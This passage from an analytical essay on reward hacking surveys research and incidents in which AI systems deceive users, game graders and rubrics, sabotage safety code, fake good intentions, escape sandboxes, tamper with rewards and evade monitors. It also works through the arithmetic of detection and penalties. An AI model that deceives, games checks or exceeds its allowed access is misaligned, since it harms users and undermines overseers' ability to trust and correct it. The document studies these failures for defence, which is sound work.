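| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8%, then 5.5% |

In one pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch case had a "soft and flexible silicone material", which was not in the product description. In a post about a bombing, it gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. The models did this even though they were instructed to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased, from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 percent for Llama.

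The simulated customers read the pitches but not the product descriptions, so they could not penalize a pitch for inventing a material, even if the invention helped it win. The contests did not measure honesty, but they measured persuasion well. When El and Zou asked real people which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy, the participants chose the trained Llama model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly what the simulation predicted.

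The abstract gives more dramatic figures, including a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. It also reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised deception by 5.7 percent. After training, Llama made about three more deceptive pitches per thousand, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model.

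The pattern also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of with biographies, the trained models still won more contests, and populism and misleading pitches still increased. But disinformation in the campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The training applied about as weak a selection pressure as possible, since it kept the better of two messages and went through the data once. The small effects are therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a model that a company trained on sales for months. They do show that deception can arise while the rewarded number improves, and that the number can't be used to detect it.

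### Users who are easy to influence

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model can change the mind of the person who scores it. In each of several rounds, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with the latest version of the model.

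In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it suggested that the trip was a bad idea, for instance because of the weather. In another setting, users were deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. The model learned to leave out the dangers, because simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation highly. Williams and colleagues admit that the second setting is unrealistic.

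They then changed the mix of users so that, in conversations modelled on therapy, only 2 percent rewarded the model for encouraging things like drug use. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them and gave the other users appropriate advice. It could still identify the 2 percent when their descriptions did not say that they were gullible.

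An example with invented numbers shows why training moves in this direction. Suppose the 2 percent give a reward of 1 for encouragement and −1 for good advice, and everyone else does the reverse. A model that gives everybody good advice averages $0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96$, and one that encourages everybody averages −0.96. A model that encourages only the 2 percent and gives everyone else good advice averages 1. The extra 0.04 is easy to overlook, but it comes entirely from harming the most vulnerable users. A developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 percent chance ($0.98^{50}$) of seeing none from these users.

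Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model talked more users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

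The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to exploit, so the results can't show how common such users are. But the argument holds if even a few exist, and it is hard to believe that a service with millions of users would have none. The results are also directly relevant to Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme, in which the user's satisfaction corrects every other signal, because a model that learns about each user to serve them better also learns what will make that user satisfied with bad service.

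### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that used ratings from real users. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

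The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, more recent data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users can favour agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

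OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched because the trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial could hardly have caught the fault. OpenAI says that in such trials it measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people use the product. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had also been part of the reward, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial. The testers' vague unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on these measures. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases on the basis of such judgements even when the measured results are good.

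*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first statement, which admitted that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who likes an answer today may think differently of it a month later, after acting on it, but a thumbs-up records only the first opinion.

### Worlds that do not keep score

Open-ended games let researchers study goals that are hard to measure without affecting anyone's health or vote. Minecraft, for example, has no final score, and no program can reliably decide whether a player has built an attractive house. In 2021, Rohin Shah and colleagues launched MineRL BASALT, a competition with four Minecraft tasks of this kind. The tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house that matched the village's style. The organisers supplied recordings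 of human players but no reward function. People then watched pairs of videos and judged which player had done better, and the organisers turned these judgements into ratings like those used in chess. Human players clearly outperformed the entries in both 2021 and 2022.

Human judges can compare a few finished agents in this way, but they can't score every attempt during training. In *SIMA 2*, SIMA Team (2025) used a model to score them instead. SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent built on the company's Gemini language model. It sees a game's screen, controls the keyboard and mouse, and learned to play mostly from human recordings. When it enters a new game, one Gemini model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the attempts. SIMA Team report that the agent taught itself new skills this way and that, over a range of games, it "substantially closes the gap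 with human performance". The researchers could check some of this independently because their Minecraft test used 50 mining, crafting and fighting tasks whose success a program can detect, a check that wasn't available for building waterfalls and village houses.

A judge's mistakes matter most when the agent is new to a world. Suppose the judge accepts 95 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures. If the agent succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts, the judge accepts 4.75 percent of all attempts correctly and 9.5 percent wrongly, so two thirds of the rewarded attempts are failures. If the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, fewer than 3 percent of the rewarded attempts are failures. An agent that learns from scratch therefore gets its worst feedback when it depends on feedback most. Training can average out random mistakes, but if the judge always mistakes the same kind of failure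 for success, the agent learns to fail in that way.

Agents can also produce the evidence a judge looks for without succeeding at the task. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success. When a judge sees only the screen, the agent controls what it sees by pointing the camera. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that a reward from an AI judge inherits that model's blind spots. Using models from one family as both agent and judge, as SIMA 2 does, may make shared blind spots more likely.

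### Rubrics for work without a checkable answer

A doctor's advice or an explanation of a scientific idea can be good in many different ways, and no program can compare it with a single right answer. Developers therefore give a judging model a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question, and the judge decides whether an answer meets each one. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe, criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge thinks it applies and 0 otherwise. Desirable features have positive weights and faults have negative ones. The reward is

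$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Suppose a patient asks about chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for saying when to call an ambulance, 5 for mentioning heart attacks, 2 for mentioning muscle strain and 2 for asking when the pain began. An answer that does the first three things scores 12 out of 14, or 0.86, and adding the question about timing raises it to 1. If the answer also recommends a useless drug, it still scores 1, because no criterion covers this. A fifth criterion, with a weight of −6 for useless drugs, would reduce the score to 14 out of 20, or 0.7, but whoever writes the rubric would have to anticipate the mistake.

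Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on thousands of medical and scientific questions with such rubrics. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its scores did not affect training. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

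| Judge used in training | Subject | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model peaked partway through training, then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, it kept improving until training ended. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the smaller one did, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the language model made little difference.

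The judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36 percent of the 53,447 cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only some of a criterion's several requirements. In 35 percent, it gave credit for something that the answer implied or left out. In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted something on the right topic that wasn't the specific point. Mistakes like these could reward an answer for including everything vaguely relevant.

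The three panel members are also models and can be wrong. But Mahmoud and colleagues count a credit as mistaken only when all three reject it, so the true rates of mistaken credit may well be higher.

Even with the stronger judge, the trained model's answers were more complete than the original model's but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Every criterion in these rubrics had a positive weight, so a longer answer could gain points but not lose any. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this is the cause, though their evidence is correlational. HealthBench also scores answers against written criteria, which may be why scores on it improved steadily under the strong judge.

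The study also describes a warning sign that is easy to measure. The researchers had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the judge's own score kept rising. A developer could stop training there without needing the panel's scores. The warning sign can detect a bad judge, but it wouldn't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric.

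Other researchers are working on defences. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to see when a model begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This should discourage answers tailored to one list, but an answer that pads every topic would still do well. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubrics before training starts. This addresses missing criteria more directly, as long as the repair finds them.

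### Adding more signals

Defenders of measured rewards can reply that designers should use more than one measurement. OpenAI still holds that better and more comprehensive reward signals produce better models, though it adds that each signal "has its quirks". In the earlier bell-curve example, half of any high score was true value and half was error. If a designer averages four signals whose errors are unrelated, the share of true value rises from 50 to 80 percent. But if half of the variance in each signal's error comes from a shared cause, the share rises only to 62 percent, and adding more signals cannot raise it above 67 percent.

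Thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and time spent in an app all improve when people enjoy a conversation, so they share much of their error, and using all three adds little to using one. A blood test or a record of returned goods adds more, because flattery doesn't affect it. The weight given to each signal also matters, since OpenAI added a signal and ended up with a worse model.

Economist Daron Acemoglu recommends nearly the opposite in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*. He suspects that training one general model on many narrow measures distorts it, and he wants simpler measures and models that each do one kind of work. A narrow task makes it easier to see what the measure leaves out, but it doesn't ensure that the measure is sound. El and Zou's sales models still made more false claims, even though they had one narrow task and one simple measure.

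### Measuring what happens later

Counting later results would remove some of the reward for deception. An agent that falsely claims to have booked a flight gets a thumbs-up today, but the traveller discovers the lie at the airport. Suppose the thumbs-up is worth 1 and the traveller's rating 60 days later is −5. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the later rating counts as $-5 \times 0.99^{60} \approx -2.7$, so lying lowers the agent's total reward. With a factor of 0.97, it counts as only −0.8, so lying raises the total. Designers who want later results to matter therefore have to train agents to give weight to the distant future, which Byrnes regards as a danger in itself.

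Late measurements also miss people who leave early. A user whom the model talked out of booking never reaches the airport, and so never reports a problem. In the terms of Parisi and colleagues, the agent's own action has led to a state in which the monitor shows $\bot$. A company that averages only the ratings it receives would see its average rise as more of its dissatisfied customers gave up before rating. To avoid this, it has to follow up a random sample of everyone who began a conversation, including those who left without booking.

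### Letting users correct the reward

Silver and Sutton rely most on correction by users, and the GPT-4o case gives this some support. OpenAI watched early use of the model, including user feedback, and concluded within two days of the full release that something was wrong. The harm was visible, many people could compare the new model with the old one, and OpenAI could restore the earlier version in about a day.

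Users can't correct problems they don't notice, though. The 2 percent of users in Williams and colleagues' study were pleased with the advice that harmed them, so they would probably not have complained. For a health assistant or a chatbot that people use for therapy, useful corrections would have to come partly from someone the assistant has had no chance to persuade, such as a doctor who examines the patient without reading the conversation.

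## Whether faulty rewards can be found and corrected in time

Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a wrong reward as its faults appear. How well that works depends on how soon someone notices a fault and how much the agent has learned from it by then. The company that makes the programming tool Cursor has described this process in a product that people use every day, where conditions for it are nearly ideal.

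### A new version every five hours

Cursor trains its model, Composer, mostly in simulated coding environments. Each one combines a task, some files and tools, and a grader, which is the test, program or model that scores the agent's work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so Cursor also trains Composer on its conversations with real users.

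Each training cycle starts by collecting billions of tokens from people's use of the current version. Software converts users' reactions into rewards, which are then used to train the model. Before release, the new version has to pass tests that check whether it has got worse in some unexpected way. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. The short cycle also means the model learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make the model more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.

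A test of the method on Composer 1.5 compared versions of the model on live users. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and waiting times fell by 10.3 percent. These improvements look modest, though the post gives no starting values or margins of error.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. At first, the company discarded any example in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to make an invalid call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a negative reward.

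Suppose, with invented numbers, that a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20 percent chance of succeeding. An honest attempt averages $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, while a broken call, which is discarded, counts for nothing. Discarding broken calls strengthens them indirectly. Training makes the failed attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, outputs that aren't penalized become more likely. The company fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, an honest attempt is the better choice again. The post doesn't explain how the team noticed this hack.

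In the second, subtler hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, which they don't specify, asking more often never began to lower its reward overall. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. The team caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised.

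Any one of those questions could have looked sensible to the user who received it. The problem was visible only in aggregate, and the company found it because somebody was already tracking how often Composer edited code.

### Which hacks become bug reports

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, because the model can exploit every step that turns behaviour into a reward. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users object when their work isn't done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

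The argument that a higher reward means a better model holds by definition when the reward captures what users want, but a hack is possible only when it doesn't. The company learns about a hack if it annoys people or shifts a number that someone is watching. Otherwise, the reward goes up and nobody reports a problem.

Suppose a user asks Composer to repair a program that fails a test, and Composer adds a line that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. The test passes, the user keeps the edit and nobody complains, so the hack counts as a success on two of the measures in the company's comparison. The user may discover the hack a month later, but Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That would expose more faults,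 but only those users can see in the result.

Public complaints give some idea of what users notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. About 43 percent describe an agent that did more than it was asked, and 17 percent describe destructive actions. Only 6 percent are about reward hacking, and 1.2 percent are about tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them. Reward hacking may be rare, or users may notice a deleted folder sooner than a test that checks nothing.

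Fast training cycles also let a fault spread quickly. In the earlier example, where one behaviour in 10,000 triggers a fault, the agent triggered it 69 percent of the time after ten rounds of training. At five hours a round, ten rounds take about two days, roughly as long as OpenAI took to recognise that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong.

### Looking for scores that are too good

An evaluator without millions of users has to search for hacks. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how it searched for them in OpenAI's o3. It used two methods because its tasks had two kinds of score.

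On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks with open-ended scores, METR read the runs with suspiciously high scores and found hacking in three groups of tasks. It then read every run in those groups and found far more, including many failed attempts to cheat that had not produced high scores. On HCAST, a larger set of tasks, many scores are pass or fail, so a successful cheat can get the same score as honest work. There, METR had another model read the outputs and report anything suspicious. Both methods raised many false alarms.

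In the most exploitable RE-Bench task, a model has to make a training script run faster while leaving the finished network nearly unchanged. It can instead copy the finished network that the grader uses for comparison. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* puts METR's rate of hacking on this task at almost 100 percent. According to a machine-written summary on the Longterm Wiki, o3 hacked in only 1 to 2 percent of its attempts overall, but 43 times more often where it could see how the scoring worked. A developer who checked a few runs at random across all tasks could easily have missed hacking that occurred nearly every time in one of them.

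NIST, the US standards agency, notes that another outside evaluator, Scale AI, found the same problem as METR when it caught models searching the internet for answers to the benchmark they were taking. According to Infosecurity Magazine, METR also found that telling models not to hack had a negligible effect.

These results are dated, since o3 is several generations old. But both methods searched for hacks in a model that had finished training and had already learned to hack.

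### What a model learns along with cheating

A faulty reward that is discovered late can do more than waste computing time. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on one kind of task can teach a model much more than how to cheat on that task. They gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat, such as making the program exit before any test has run so that no test can fail. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models.

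The researchers tracked the model on six measures of wider misbehaviour. All six rose at about the time successful hacks passed 2 percent of attempts. For comparison, they ran the same training with hacking discouraged.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes wider misbehaviour that nobody had trained the model to show. The model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with the code for their safety study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. The Longterm Wiki's summary gives rates of 12 percent for sabotage and 50 percent for faking good intentions.

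The study doesn't show how often this would happen by accident, because the researchers had told the model about the hacks. It is better evidence of what happens once a model has started to cheat. A smaller experiment, *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, also found that cheating spreads. After researchers trained GPT-4.1 models on examples of hacking in tasks where it did little harm, the rate of successful hacking in tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. The tasks were all synthetic and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the hacking to carry over.

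### Ordinary safety training, and permission to cheat

Anthropic first tried to repair the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks. A partial repair like this can be worse than none, because a developer who tests mostly by chatting with the model would conclude that it had worked.

Inoculation prompting worked better. Developers leave the loophole open but tell the model during training that using it is allowed. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reprints a range of such prompts. In the most permissive one, developers tell the model that the run is meant to find weak points in the environments and ask it to hack whenever it can. In the strictest one, they warn that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such hacks.

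Models given permission to cheat during training misbehaved 75 to 90 percent less outside the coding tasks, according to the same machine-written summary. Strict warnings increased the misbehavior. The proposed explanation is that cheating after a warning teaches a model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, but if it has permission, it learns only that this exercise allows cheating. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses the technique.

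METR's finding about instructions concerned a model that had already been trained, whereas these prompts change what a model learns from being rewarded. Giving the model permission to exploit the reward limits the damage but doesn't fix the reward. The program that exits before its tests run still gets full marks, and the developer still has a model that has practised avoiding the task.

Later studies found other remedies inadequate. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to build the permission into the model beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This did not prevent the wider misbehaviour, although the reinforcement learning was brief and used only 103 coding problems. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested character training, which teaches a model a set of values or rules before reinforcement learning starts. Researchers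 gave an open model this training, then rewarded it in coding environments with loopholes. They tested it on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Character training did not prevent the hacking. It seems unwise to leave a known loophole open and rely on the model's good character.

### Three days undone and a month frozen

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, is the fullest public account of a developer trying to catch these faults during training. It reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, tended to reward hack, and that Anthropic detected this only late in training. The company has since built monitoring that reviews every environment before and during a run.

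In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic went back to a version that had not yet learned these habits and changed the environments. It lost only three days of training because both habits were visible in the model's text.

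By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Rewarding or punishing that text can teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which would remove one of the best ways to catch a hack. In April, the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults ranging from loopholes to broken tasks.

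Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable, to see what effect the faults would have had. The model became strongly motivated to score well. In simulated tests, it broke out of its isolated computer and attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward function, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor the company's public models behaved nearly as badly.

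This follow-up removes one doubt about the 2025 study because it used loopholes that Anthropic had built by mistake. But it still concentrated them in a way that no ordinary training run would. Anthropic also judged its own work and has an interest in concluding that its monitoring prevented something worse.

Monitoring also missed serious incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests that a contractor had mistakenly connected to the internet. It had found those three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In a later assessment, it reported a fourth case, from January, that was discovered only in August. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not warned of behaviour this serious. One of its monitors would also have missed the worst case, because it reads the model's reasoning, which led it to treat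 the targets as simulated.

### One grade for admitting failure and for cheating

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of computer security skills called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent proves that it has exploited a given weakness by retrieving secret text called a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

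Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the weakness they were supposed to use didn't let anyone in. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the grader would also read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Cotra made the same point in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), where she said that the agents carried on after they had found the answers.

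As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents feared. A statement quoted in the newsletter EHO Musings likewise says that the grader didn't look at how an agent had reached its answer, and that the agents gained no advantage in their scores. They could have passed by submitting the flags on the first evening.

According to the Romanian site Financiarul, which relays an October article in Fortune, Brad Knox and two co-authors found that agents unable to solve their task received the same failing grade whether they admitted this or were caught cheating. Knox thinks this grading was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

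Knox's finding and the missing check are consistent because the rules the agents expected differed from the grader OpenAI ran. The agents expected that getting caught would leave them no worse off than giving up, but the actual grader would not have caught them.

OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company found out the next day that its agents were responsible. It has since acknowledged that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

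### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose that an agent can't solve its task. It scores 0 if it admits this and 1 if it cheats without being caught. Let $d$ be the probability that the grader detects a cheat and $P$ the penalty for it. Cheating then earns on average

$$(1-d) - dP.$$

This is less than 0, the score for honesty, only if

$$P > \frac{1-d}{d}.$$

| Chance of detection $d$ | Penalty must exceed | Average score for cheating with no penalty |
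|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |

If admitted failure and detected cheating receive the same grade, the penalty $P$ is 0. Cheating then earns a higher grade on average than admitting failure unless detection is certain. A better detector alone therefore can't remove the incentive to cheat, but a good detector combined with a small penalty can.

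An agent may also be able to lower $d$. A penalty of 1 deters cheating at $d = 0.8$, where a cheat averages −0.6. If the agent lowers $d$ to 0.2, the average rises to 0.6 and the penalty no longer deters cheating. The penalty also gives an agent that intends to cheat more reason to hide, because this drop in detection raises its average by 1.2 points, compared with 0.6 without the penalty. Byrnes claims that repair eventually fails because a capable enough agent will work to lower $d$.

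Large penalties also lower honest agents' reward when the grader raises false alarms. With $P = 4$ and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, an honest success earns an average of $0.95 - 0.05 \times 4 = 0.75$ instead of 1. METR's methods raised many false alarms, which were tolerable only because a person read the flagged runs.

Another option is to reward honesty. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes the company's plan to use more graders that assess how an agent did a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If an honest stop receives a reward of $h$, the penalty has to exceed only $(1-d-h)/d$. At $h = 0.3$, no penalty is needed when $d$ is 0.8, and the penalty must exceed 2.5 when $d$ is 0.2.

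An agent that receives a reward of 0.3 for stopping gets more reward on average by stopping whenever its chance of honest success is below 30 percent. Composer's clarifying questions were a hack of this kind. OpenAI can avoid the problem by rewarding stopping only when the task is broken, but then the grader has to identify the broken tasks, and in July the test's own developers did not know which ones were broken.

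### What the scoring explains and what training may explain

A grade given in an evaluation doesn't normally train the model, so the equal grades can't have taught these agents to cheat during the test. At most, they meant that an agent that already wanted to pass had no reason to prefer giving up. The scoring also explains why the agents directed their effort at the grader, which they believed was keeping them from passing. It doesn't explain why passing mattered so much to them, or why they joined an attack they recognised as outside their task.

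Earlier training could explain that part, and impossible tasks may be especially harmful there. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an impossible task, and training again strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. In seven, the model admits failure and scores 0, and in one it cheats.

- If the grader misses the cheat, it scores 1 and the average is 0.125. Training strengthens the cheat and weakens all seven honest attempts.
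- If the grader catches the cheat and gives it 0, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing.
- If the grader catches it and gives −1, the average is −0.125. Training weakens the cheat and strengthens the honest attempts.

Under the equal grades that Knox and his co-authors describe, a model learns to cheat when its cheating goes undetected and learns nothing when it is caught, so over many tasks training can only push it towards cheating. No public evidence shows that OpenAI graded its training tasks this way. But Anthropic reports that, in its experience, environments that invite cheating or can't be solved without it contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. The model it trained on 80 hackable environments also behaved in some ways like the agents in July.

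The experiment used a different company's model, and the resemblance doesn't prove a shared cause. Anthropic searched its own training for the source of its July incidents and found no single root cause. Its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. This tendency appeared in some training runs but did not grow during them, which suggests the environments were not directly rewarding it.

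*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) also provides evidence about motive, from agents working on 20 small coding tasks in an isolated setting. In 97 percent of the episodes in which they cheated, the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that this conflicted with what they had been asked to do, and in 35 percent they considered whether they would be caught. The penalty arithmetic describes the agents that considered being caught fairly well. In the other episodes, a threatened penalty might not have entered the agent's reasoning. A penalty applied during training could still have reduced cheating in those episodes, because training changes how often a model cheats whether or not the model thinks about the risk.

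### Hacking rates in late 2026

In late 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 tests, including one for reward hacking. The rates in the table come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on coverage by TechCrunch.

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking in 25 scenarios |
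|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, though UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* notes that Grok and Gemini did worse still. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too wide to be measurement error. Since these are all recent models from large companies, the gap suggests that developers can substantially reduce reward hacking if they work on it.

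The exact figures are less trustworthy, because twenty-five scenarios cover only a few of the ways to cheat. *CheatBench* (2026), another test of current agents, found that they often cheat and that the measured rates depend on how the task is framed, which tools the agent may use, how the grader behaves and which software runs the agent. There is also no clear trend over time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they hack more often.

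A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Financiarul reports that an outside evaluator had already found such recognition in roughly 41 to 51 percent of cases for GPT-6 Astra. Good behaviour under test is therefore particularly hard to interpret for the model with the best score in the table.

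### Reviewing tens of thousands of environments

Live users and outside tests can each catch some faults, but it is most useful to find a faulty reward before a model trains on it. According to Financiarul, companies now run tens of thousands of reinforcement learning exercises at once and leave much of the setup and monitoring to other models. Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, said this growth has made it harder and more laborious to check every scenario for unintended solutions.

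Suppose a company has 20,000 environments and 10 percent of them are faulty, close to the share that Anthropic flagged during its freeze. An automated monitor flags 90 percent of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest, which produces 1,800 true alarms and 1,800 false ones. Reviewing them all at half an hour each would take one person about a working year. Because half the alarms are false, the reviewer gets used to dismissing them. If the reviewer also dismisses one in five of the true alarms, 360 flagged environments with real faults stay in training, along with the 200 faulty ones that the monitor missed.

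The numbers are invented, but Anthropic did find that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' correct alarms about environments, and it is now tightening the rules for dismissing an alarm.

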